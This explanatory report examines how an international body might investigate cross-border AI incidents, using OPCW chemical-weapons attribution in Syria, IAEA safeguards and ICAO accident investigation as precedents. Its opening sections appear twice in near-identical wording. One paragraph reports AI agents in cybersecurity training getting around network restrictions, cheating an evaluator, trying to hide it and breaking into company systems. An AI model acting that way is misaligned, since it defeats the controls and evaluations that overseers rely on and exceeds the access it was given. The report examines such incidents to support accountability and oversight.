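# How an International Body Could Investigate AI Incidents and Assign Responsibility: Precedents from Chemical Weapons, Nuclear Safeguards and Aviation

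## What does it mean for an international body to assign responsibility?

To assign responsibility for a harm, an investigator must establish what happened and then link it to someone. Within one country, police, courts and accident boards share this work. When the harm crosses borders and the governments concerned distrust one another, states have sometimes given part of this work to an international organisation. Such organisations have investigated chemical attacks, undeclared nuclear activity and airliner losses. Researchers and diplomats now ask whether one could also investigate serious AI incidents. A serious AI incident is an event in which the misuse or failure of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm that concerns more than one state. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) calls for stronger institutions to detect,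 investigate and learn from AI incidents before they grow into wider crises.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one, gets into the computer systems of hospitals in four countries. Surgeons lose their patients' records, ambulances go to the wrong places, and several people die. A company in State A built the model the agent runs on. A firm in State B set the agent up and pays for its servers. Officials in one of the four countries suspect that State C's intelligence service instructed the firm. All three states deny fault.

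The case is invented, but it resembles a milder recent incident. On 23 September 2026, Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Five questions

A demand to know who is to blame for the hospitals runs together five questions:

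1. What happened?
2. Did an AI system cause it?
3. Which model was it?
4. Who operated the model?
5. Is a state responsible?

Each question depends on different evidence, so an investigator can answer one but not the next. The hospitals hold most of the evidence for the first question. Their staff can describe the failures, and their server logs show when the failures began. This work is fact-finding, and it may not identify who caused the failures.

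It can be hard to establish whether AI caused a harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for deciding which incidents call for an international response. The first step is to judge whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence, and to discard the incident if it was not. When the researchers tried the scheme on ten cases, it worked reliably where the harm began at a definite moment and the AI's part lay within an identifiable chain of events, as in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. It was harder to apply to psychological harm that builds up over many chatbot conversations. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and the researchers could not answer that for any single conversation. They had to group conversations together before they could judge the harm at all. The hospital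 case is closer to the espionage case, but State A could still argue that a human intruder did the real damage and used the agent for one minor step.

Investigators must then work out which model the agent ran on, and the trail may pass through several companies in several countries. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes judging international cooperation by whether investigators can follow an incident across organisations and borders without losing the chain of responsibility or needlessly exposing sensitive information. To make this possible, it recommends compatible event records and reliable ways to identify a model.

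Attribution, a finding about who or what was responsible, can mean several things. Identifying the model would lead investigators to the company in State A, which may have done no more than sell access to a customer. Identifying that customer, a firm in State B, would not show whether the firm was careless, malicious or under orders. If it was under orders, somebody would have to decide whether those orders made the attack an act of State C under the rules of state responsibility, which determine when international law counts an act as a state's own. An official who announces that investigators have "attributed" the hospital attack might therefore mean only that they have identified the model.

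### Facts and law

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to distinguish findings of fact from findings of law with unusual care. Its members are the 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. A permanent technical staff inspects and investigates, while a 41-state Executive Council and a Conference of all members make decisions. After a contested vote in the Conference in 2018, the staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

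The IIT's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) covers an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital, injuring 35 people identified by name or code and affecting dozens more. It also identified the airbase from which the helicopter took off and the force that controlled it.

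## What does it mean for an international body to assign responsibility?

To assign responsibility for a harm, an investigator has to establish what happened and then link it to someone. Within one country, police, courts and accident boards share this work. When the harm crosses borders and the governments concerned distrust one another, states have sometimes given part of the work to an international organisation. Such organisations have investigated chemical attacks, undeclared nuclear activity and the loss of airliners. Researchers and diplomats now ask whether one could also investigate a serious AI incident, meaning an event in which the misuse or failure of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm that concerns more than one state. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) calls for stronger institutions to detect, investigate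 and learn from AI incidents before they grow into wider crises.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one, gets into the computer systems of hospitals in four countries. Surgeons lose their patients' records, ambulances go to the wrong places, and several people die. A company in State A built the model the agent runs on. A firm in State B set up the agent and pays for its servers. Officials in one of the four countries suspect that State C's intelligence service gave the firm its instructions. All three states deny fault.

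The case is invented, but it has a mild recent parallel. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's Prime Minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics.

### Five questions

A demand to know who is to blame for the hospitals runs together five questions:

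1. What happened?
2. Did an AI system cause it?
3. Which model was it?
4. Who operated the model?
5. Is a state responsible?

Each question depends on different evidence, so an investigator may be able to answer one but not the next. The hospitals hold most of the evidence for the first. Staff can describe the failures, and server logs show when they began. This is fact-finding, and it may end without establishing who did what.

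Whether AI caused an incident is easier to judge for some harms than for others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for deciding which incidents call for an international response. The first step is to decide whether AI was a causal factor and attach a level of confidence to the answer. The scheme discards incidents in which AI was not a causal factor. When the researchers tried it on ten cases, it worked reliably where the harm began at a definite moment and the AI's part lay within an identifiable chain of events, as in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. For psychological harm that builds up over many chatbot conversations, the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI gave no answer for any single conversation, so the researchers had to group the conversations before they could judge the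 harm. The hospital case resembles the espionage case, but State A could still argue that a human intruder did the real damage and used the agent for one minor step.

If the investigators get past that, they still have to work out which model the agent ran on, and the trail may pass through several companies in several countries. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes judging international cooperation by whether investigators can follow an incident across organisations and borders without losing the chain of responsibility or needlessly exposing sensitive information. Its recommendations include compatible event records and reliable ways to identify a model.

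Identifying the model would lead investigators to the company in State A, which may have done no more than sell access to a customer. If they then found the customer in State B, they still would not know whether the firm was careless or under orders. If it was under orders, somebody would have to decide whether those orders made the attack an act of State C under the rules of state responsibility, the part of international law that determines when an act counts as a state's own. Attribution, a finding about who or what was responsible, can therefore mean several things. An official who announces that investigators have "attributed" the hospital attack might mean only that they have identified the model.

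### Facts and law

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to separate findings of fact from findings of law with unusual care. Its members are the 193 states that belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. A permanent technical staff inspects and investigates, while a 41-state Executive Council and a Conference of all the members make the decisions. After a contested Conference vote in 2018, the staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

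The IIT's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) deals with an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which released chlorine about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 named people. It also identified the airbase the helicopter had flown from and the force that controlled it.

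The IIT makes only factual findings, not legal ones. In its terms, a factual finding concerns the facts that link a specific piece of human conduct to a person or entity, while a legal finding concerns whether that conduct was wrongful and what liability follows. The team describes itself as "not a judicial body". It has no authority to assign individual criminal responsibility or to make final findings of noncompliance with the Convention. It cites a 1991 UN General Assembly declaration, under which a fact-finding body should confine its report to findings of fact.

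In the hospital example, a factual finding might be that an officer of State C's intelligence service paid the firm in State B and sent it a list of targets. A legal conclusion would be that State C thereby broke international law and owes compensation.

The distinction between factual findings and legal conclusions is less sharp in practice than on paper. The IIT's mandate extends to naming governments, an air force is part of the state, and the Convention forbids any use of chemical weapons, so a reader of the Kafr Zeita findings can easily draw the legal conclusion. This would often be harder in an AI case, because the operator might be a private firm with an uncertain tie to any government, and lawyers might disagree about which rule the attack had broken.

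### Who investigates and who votes

A secretariat is the permanent technical staff of an international body such as the OPCW. In the OPCW's policy-making organs, the Executive Council and the Conference, member states vote on what the secretariat reports. The IIT sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and passes information to a separate UN mechanism that prepares files for criminal courts. The team regards its work mainly as an aid to the OPCW's policy-making organs, which alone can determine that a member has breached the Convention and decide what should follow.

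The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the work in much the same way. The agency, which has about 180 members, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, include on-site inspections, design verification and environmental sampling. Inspectors report through the Director General to the 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has failed to comply.

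The split lets inspectors follow the evidence without considering what their governments want to hear, and it leaves elected governments to take political responsibility for any accusation. But a well-supported finding can lead to no action if too few governments vote for it. The split can also tempt governments to dispute the investigators' conclusions when they actually object to the consequences.

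Neither organisation can do much to force a state that refuses to correct a breach. The IAEA depends on the consent of the states that sign up and cannot enforce compliance on its own, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Its Board can report the breach to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, a power that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes as a pattern for AI. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

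The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member, so one permanent member can block a resolution that the other fourteen members support. An abstention does not block a decision. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, so a permanent member cannot on its own prevent the Council from discussing an incident. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto those measures in its own case.

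If State C or a close ally held a permanent seat, the Security Council could meet about the hospitals and hear the investigators, then fail to act. This is a real possibility for AI, since the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have the veto. No state can block a decision alone in the OPCW's Executive Council or on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so a large enough majority there can find against a great power's ally. The veto matters afterwards, when the finding has to be enforced.

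### Three models of a finding

The OPCW's work in Syria is a model for **naming a perpetrator**. Investigators start from an attack and work back towards the people and units behind it. In the hospital case, they would name the firm that ran the agent and the office in State C that gave the firm its instructions.

In the IAEA's model, **finding a breach**, inspectors check whether a state has followed a rule by comparing what it has declared with what they observe. They can find a breach without an attack or a victim, for example if they discover an undeclared facility. If State A had promised other governments that its companies would test their models in a certain way, a similar inspectorate could report that State A had broken the promise, regardless of who attacked the hospitals. But this model needs an agreed rule, and states have not accepted obligations on AI that come with inspections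 like the IAEA's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the knowledge its findings depend on.

Aviation supplies the third model, **investigating without blame**. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and sets common standards for civil flight. The state where an accident happens normally investigates it, rather than ICAO's own staff, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. No ICAO organ votes on the cause. The investigation aims only to prevent a recurrence, and investigators keep it separate from any inquiry into fault. The rules also cover near misses, as Gomez and colleagues note. In the hospital case, a no-blame investigation might explain how the agent obtained its passwords and what every other hospital should change by next week, without mentioning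 State C.

ICAO's standards have spread widely even though it has little power to punish. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang attributes this to a modest duty in the Chicago Convention. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and the other members can see it. This arrangement works best where every state wants the same outcome, such as safe aircraft. A government that ordered an attack on hospitals has no such interest in a candid report, and a no-blame inquiry would probably depend on its cooperation for the evidence it most wanted to hide.

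### Why states want a finding, and why they fear one

A government whose hospitals have failed can make its own accusation, but it is a party to the dispute, and its best evidence may come from spies it cannot expose. A finding from outside investigators gives other states something to rely on before they join in sanctions. It helps if the investigators come from countries with different political allegiances. The people who worked on the IIT's Kafr Zeita report came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. A falsely suspected state might also want an inquiry, since its own denials will persuade few people.

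Governments have understandable reasons to fear an international investigation. Its findings of fact can be used as evidence in court. It may require a state to give investigators access to military sites or, in an AI case, to a company's most valuable model. A government that accepts one inquiry will also find it harder to refuse the next.

Syria shows that a government's cooperation depends heavily on what it has to lose. The IIT cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. It began work in June 2019 but never received access to the country for an investigation under President Bashar al-Assad. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access and relevant documents, the first Syrian cooperation with any IIT investigation. Opening the archives was presumably easier for them because the records concerned a defeated enemy. States can also limit their exposure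 to the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that the most intrusive inspections come under an additional, voluntary agreement, which the states that cause most concern can decline.

The United States has already voiced this reluctance about AI. When the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI, in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

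### No mandate for AI

As of early December 2026, no international body has a mandate to investigate AI incidents, though several have similar tasks. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two bodies' job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries. The Panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI. In the hospital case, an investigator limited to non-military AI might have to stop once the evidence pointed to State C's armed forces.

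The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has nevertheless produced the closest thing yet to an international account of an AI incident. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel's September brief on these events, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. The brief made no recommendations.

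Even this drew a complaint about blame from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026). *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* objected that the Panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure of alignment, the fit between the model's goals and what people intended, when it should have looked to corporate oversight. The charge is not entirely fair, because the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gave the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But it used its gravest language for training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The dispute is over which cause to emphasize, and even a body that only describes an incident has to make that choice.

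Outside the UN, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, offers a common format for reporting AI incidents. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that help governments compare incidents but give nobody the power to investigate them. The United States and China have a narrow bilateral arrangement on AI incidents. Twenty-nine states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and eight more soon joined. It has the familiar structure of a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the organization's three priorities as building capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's role. Investigation is not among them, though the Council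 may set up subsidiary bodies.

States could still improvise an inquiry through the UN. The UN Charter allows the Security Council to investigate any situation that might endanger peace, subject to the veto. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created the mechanism that now receives the IIT's evidence on Syria. But such an inquiry would have to find staff and negotiate access after the hospitals had already failed. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent, credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

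## How did the chemical weapons body gain the power to name perpetrators?

The OPCW had no means of identifying attackers when reports of chemical weapons began to come out of Syria's civil war in late 2012, and Syria was not yet a member. Syria joined in the autumn of 2013, after a large sarin attack on the Ghouta area of Damascus nearly led the United States and France to take military action against it. An international operation destroyed the stockpile that the government declared, but reports of attacks continued, many of them involving chlorine. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. By early 2019 the mission had considered more than 80 allegations and found use confirmed or highly likely in 41 cases, according to *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob,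 2019). It had no mandate to find out who was responsible.

### The Security Council's attempt

In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to take over where the Fact-Finding Mission had to stop. The JIM was to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments behind the attacks that the mission had confirmed or thought likely. The Council used its binding powers to oblige Syria, and everyone fighting there, to give the JIM access to places, people and materials.

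The JIM examined 11 cases. It held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It blamed Islamic State for two attacks with sulphur mustard. It reached no conclusion in the other five cases.

Russia, Syria's ally, supported the JIM's creation and agreed in 2016 to extend it for a year. As Russia's own part in the war grew, its diplomats began to question the investigators' impartiality. On 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM reported on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a renewal. It blocked another renewal in November, and the mandate lapsed. According to Becker-Jakob, Russia wanted a successor in which the Security Council would have a larger part in choosing the investigators and in deciding afterwards who was guilty. Most Council members refused. The change would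 presumably have let Russia veto a finding as well as an inquiry.

The JIM began with about as firm a legal basis as an international inquiry can have, including the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. That was not enough to keep it running once it had blamed an ally of one of those members.

### The special session

For the next half-year the Fact-Finding Mission kept confirming attacks, but the JIM had no successor to identify who was responsible. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reported that Russia vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to restart an inquiry. Meanwhile, pressure to identify perpetrators grew. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English town of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. In April, after reports of a chemical attack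 on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes before the Fact-Finding Mission had investigated. Üzümcü called the lack of attribution a "major gap" and said the OPCW itself might fill it.

The OPCW's Conference appealed to Britain and its allies because Russia has one vote there and no veto. On 29 May, 11 states asked for a special session, and more than 64, about a third of the membership, backed the request. Some members would have preferred to wait for the regular Conference in November, to allow more time to seek a consensus. The sponsors answered that the use of chemical weapons by states and armed groups posed an "unprecedented threat" to the Convention (Anthony 2020, *Strengthening Global Regimes*).

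Delegates from 152 states met in The Hague on 26 June 2018. They could not agree even on the agenda, which passed by 98 votes to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). Britain had submitted a draft decision with the support of 30 other states. Five members proposed amendments to it, and the Conference rejected them all:

| Amendment proposed by | For | Against |
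|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 76 |
| Belarus | 23 | 78 |
| Venezuela | 21 | 78 |
| Iran | 19 | 79 |
| Burundi | 23 | 78 |

Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of one from Burundi, "Standing up to Protect and Uphold the CWC", which Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela supported. The Conference voted on the British text first and adopted it by 82 votes to 24. Burundi then withdrew its draft. Boris Johnson, Britain's Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that the rival texts had "sought to paralyse" the OPCW (Johnson (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*), but he was not a neutral source, since his government had proposed the text that was adopted.

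The votes did not split neatly into two blocs. India voted against all five amendments and against the decision itself. Uruguay also opposed every amendment but abstained on the decision. Algeria, Azerbaijan and Cuba supported all five amendments, then did not vote against the decision. In all, 26 states abstained on the decision, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a survey of the year's arms control.

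Those abstentions mattered a great deal because they lowered the number of votes the draft needed. Under Article VIII of the Convention, members should decide matters of substance by consensus if they can. If they cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and seeks a compromise. After that, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Members that abstain do not count as voting, so the total was 106, with 82 for and 24 against. The draft needed 71 votes and its 82 were about 77% of the total.

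The draft received 82 votes in favour, so 42 votes against would have defeated it. Its opponents had 24, and the decision would have failed if 18 of the 26 abstaining states had joined them. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That is correct, but only about 12% of all members had opposed it.

It is less clear whether anyone seriously attempted to reach consensus. The legal scholar Orakhelashvili (2020) points out in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the Conference's papers do not record an attempt. When asked about this, the OPCW's press office said only that members had followed all the rules. Johnson told Parliament that Britain had expected consensus to be impossible.

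### What the Conference ordered

Paragraph 10 of the OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) applies only to Syria. In it, the Conference told the secretariat to make arrangements to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks there by reporting all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This covered only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had found to be certain or likely and on which the JIM had not issued a report. The same decision requires the team to report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and to share its information with the General Assembly's evidence mechanism for Syria.

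The phrase about origin had a legal use. An annex to the Convention already required inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify where the weapons came from. By echoing that annex, the sponsors could present attribution as an extension of work that every member had accepted. The wording left some doubt about the team's purpose. Becker-Jakob notes that "perpetrators" suggests a criminal investigation, while "origin" is a term from disarmament. The team later settled the matter for itself by defining perpetrators broadly, as everyone directly or indirectly involved in the use of chemical weapons, not only those who had delivered the munition.

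For the rest of the world, the Conference offered help on request. It affirmed in paragraph 19 that the perpetrators should be identified whenever an attack takes place on a member's territory. Under paragraph 20, a member investigating a possible attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for technical experts to help identify those responsible, and the Director-General can bring in outside specialists.

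This is much weaker than the mandate for Syria, because it depends on a request from the state where the attack happened. It would suit a country in Britain's position after Salisbury, with its own police already investigating, but a government that had gassed its own citizens would be very unlikely to make such a request. In the invented case of the four hospitals, a similar arrangement would let the countries attacked call in experts to examine their servers, but those experts would have no right to see the records of the model's developer in State A or the intelligence service in State C.

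### A team and its budget

The secretariat now needed money for what became the IIT, so opponents of the decision had another chance to stop it. In October 2018 the draft budget for 2019 came before the Executive Council. The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its 41 members to make a substantive decision, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The budget got 27 votes, one fewer than it needed.

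It passed in November, when the Conference took it up and abstentions again dropped out of the count. Russia and Iran proposed three amendments, which all failed. McLeish gives the tallies:

| Vote in late 2018 | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2019 (Executive Council) | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| Chinese–Russian proposal for a working group to review plans for carrying out the June decision (Conference) | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
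| Budget for 2019 (Conference) | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
| Special IT fund for carrying out the June decision (Conference) | 94 | 26 | 23 | Passed |

For the first time, the OPCW needed a vote to pass its annual budget. The new budget paid for eight extra posts, equipment, services and travel. Russia put the increase at €4 million, and the secretariat sought roughly another €1.3 million in voluntary contributions in 2019. These sums are small for an international inquiry into dozens of attacks, but opponents could contest them in every budget.

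By June 2019 the secretariat had recruited a coordinator, investigators, analysts, an information systems expert, an administrative assistant and a legal adviser. The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) lists 13 countries that people working in or supporting the team came from. None of these countries was a permanent member of the Security Council. Among the 13, South Africa had voted against the decision, and Brazil, Kenya and Serbia had voted neither for nor against it. The team worked under the Director-General's authority, and its members could not seek or take instructions from any government.

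The secretariat counted at least 39 incidents since April 2014 in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found chemical weapons use or likely use. It subtracted the six that the JIM had attributed, which left at least 33. This was a generous reading of paragraph 10, which gave the team the cases on which the JIM "has not issued a report". The JIM had reported on 11 cases, but the secretariat treated the five on which the JIM could not reach a conclusion as still open.

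With eight new posts, the team could not investigate all 33 attacks, so it began with a provisional list of nine, from Al-Tamanah in April 2014 to Douma in April 2018. It chose them based on how much information the Fact-Finding Mission had already gathered, the number of casualties, the likelihood of finding more information and, where possible, the chemical involved. The attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, the subject of the team's 2026 report, was not among the nine.

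### Was the decision lawful?

The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion about the World Health Organization that a decision can be unlawful even if the organisation followed all its voting rules, because it may go beyond the powers that states gave the organisation. Russia, Iran, India and others complained that the June decision went beyond the chemical weapons body's powers.

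Russia's broadest claim was that attribution belongs to the Security Council. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued that only the Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major element of that power. This is not very convincing, because naming an attacker is not itself a sanction, even if it may lead to sanctions. By March 2019, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council, with no mandate from the Security Council, had listed 37 chemical attacks in Syria and held the government responsible for 32. Even Orakhelashvili, who considers the decision to give the OPCW this power unlawful, accepts that establishing liability does not inherently belong to the Security Council alone.

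The Security Council could order Syria to open its bases to the JIM, but the OPCW could not issue a comparable order. Orakhelashvili doubts that a team without such powers could do the JIM's job. The lack of these powers is a reason to expect less of the team, but it does not show that the Conference had no right to create it.

The argument from the Convention's text is more serious. Russia held that none of the OPCW's organs had a mandate to attribute violations, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the treaty under Article XV. India agreed that the decision was "tantamount to an amendment". A single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, so if members had accepted this view, Russia or Syria could have stopped the proposal alone, as Russia had stopped the JIM.

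Orakhelashvili gives the fullest version of this argument. The OPCW's purposes under the Convention are broad and may include attribution, but Orakhelashvili objects to the secretariat doing the work. The Conference has wide powers and can set up subsidiary bodies, yet it gave the question of responsibility to the secretariat, which has a technical, assisting role and must refer doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. Orakhelashvili adds that the secretariat's verification work concerns whether states possess undeclared weapons, not how a state has behaved in a war.

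Supporters relied on other parts of Article VIII. Paragraph 19 allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, and paragraph 20 requires it to oversee the treaty's implementation, promote its purpose and review compliance. The Convention forbids its members to use chemical weapons, and the Conference could hardly review compliance with that rule if nobody were allowed to ask who had used them.

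Paragraph 37 supports the case for the decision more than its supporters seem to have noticed. They cited it in the decision for the secretariat's duty to carry out verification. But the paragraph, which Orakhelashvili quotes in full, also requires the secretariat to perform "functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council", which answers much of the objection about the wrong organ. Verification also covers use as well as possession, since one part of the Convention's verification annex deals with investigations of alleged use. Orakhelashvili also observes that the OPCW set up no attribution mechanism after Iraq used chemical weapons, but Iraq attacked Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, before the Convention entered into force in 1997.

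The Conference can delegate only a power that it has, so the remaining dispute is whether its power to "review compliance" includes finding out who carried out a particular attack. The supporters' reading, that it does, seems better, although a reasonable lawyer could disagree.

In a statement published by its embassy in the Netherlands, *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018), India warned that the decision would give one individual, the Director-General, "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and would turn the investigator into a judge. The charge about judging is overstated, since the team cannot make a final finding that a member has breached the Convention. The concern about unchecked powers is harder to dismiss, because the Conference set no procedure for reviewing the team's conclusions. Orakhelashvili asks what would happen if members thought a finding was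 wrong but could not muster the two-thirds majority needed to say so, a question that could concern even states with no wish to protect Syria.

Later practice has favoured the supporters but has not settled the dispute. In July 2020 the Executive Council accepted the key findings of the team's first report, and a 2023 Conference decision commended the team's work (OPCW (2023)). How members apply a treaty can be evidence of what it means, but only if it shows that they agree, and Russia has never stopped objecting. In October 2025 its representative told the Executive Council that any attribution by the OPCW "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

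### The price of a majority

The legal dispute directly affected cooperation. Under the Convention, each member promises to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions, and the secretariat relied on this promise when it asked for information and access. A government that considers attribution unlawful can reply that it never accepted this function. Syria said it did not recognise the team and would not work with it, according to al-bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria*. Russia refused to cooperate with the team or help pay for it. Some states had also feared that a dispute over blame might put the Fact-Finding Mission's access at risk, because the mission worked under an agreement with the Syrian government.

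The vote also weakened consensus among the members. Georgy Kalamanov, who led the Russian delegation, compared the OPCW after the June vote to a leaking Titanic (The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018)). At their five-yearly conference to review the Convention, in November 2018, the members could not agree on a final document. They disagreed about the new team, how to describe the JIM's findings and, separately, the status of Palestine. France issued a declaration for 57 states, and Russia issued one for 26. Malaysia, which belonged to neither camp in the June vote, called the attribution decision a "rushed job". A third group of states mostly kept quiet, because they either had no strong view or saw no way to bring the others together.

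The vote was only partly to blame for this. Russia had already turned against the JIM, which it had helped to create, and the Security Council had been split over Syria long before Britain brought its draft to The Hague. The OPCW also kept working, and in November 2019 its Conference changed the Convention's list of controlled chemicals for the first time, adding the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury. More consultation might have won over India or some of the abstaining states, but probably no text could have satisfied Russia and still allowed an independent team to name the Syrian government.

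Some opponents thought the victory would be pyrrhic for another reason, which the Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020) explains. The Convention offers only limited measures against a member that breaks it, and in the gravest cases the Conference must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Britain and its allies had gone to the OPCW because the Security Council could not act, but a finding against Syria would return to the Council, where the same veto could block action. The objection is sound for binding sanctions, but without the Security Council, members could still impose sanctions of their own or, as the Conference did in 2021, take away Syria's vote.

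## How do investigators decide that the evidence is enough?

When the Conference told the OPCW's secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, it did not specify how sure investigators had to be before they named anyone. The IIT had to choose its own standard of proof, as the JIM had before it. A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an investigator may state a conclusion, and it usually depends on what will happen to the accused. A court needs stronger evidence to convict someone than a police officer needs to stop them in the street, because a wrongful conviction may take away decades of a person's life and a mistaken stop takes only a few minutes.

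### From suspicion to conviction

Five standards come up again and again, though the names and exact tests vary between countries. This table runs from the weakest to the strongest:

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that would lead an objective observer to suspect someone | Police, and the courts that review their actions | A brief stop or, under European human rights law, an arrest |
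| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a prudent person to believe the claim | The IIT, many UN inquiries, and the International Criminal Court at the warrant stage | Naming a suspected perpetrator, or issuing an arrest warrant |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | Civil courts in common-law countries | An award of damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is much more likely true than false | American courts in grave civil cases | Committing a patient to a psychiatric hospital, or ending a parent's rights |
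| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | Criminal courts | A conviction |

Courts mostly avoid putting numbers on these standards, apart from the balance of probabilities, which means anything above 50%. In 1978 an American federal judge, Jack Weinstein, asked other judges what probability they had in mind for "beyond a reasonable doubt", and their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. "Reasonable grounds" has no agreed figure and can fall below 50%. If a murder had only one killer, a detective might have reasonable grounds to believe that each of two suspects did it, but a court could not find against both on the balance of probabilities.

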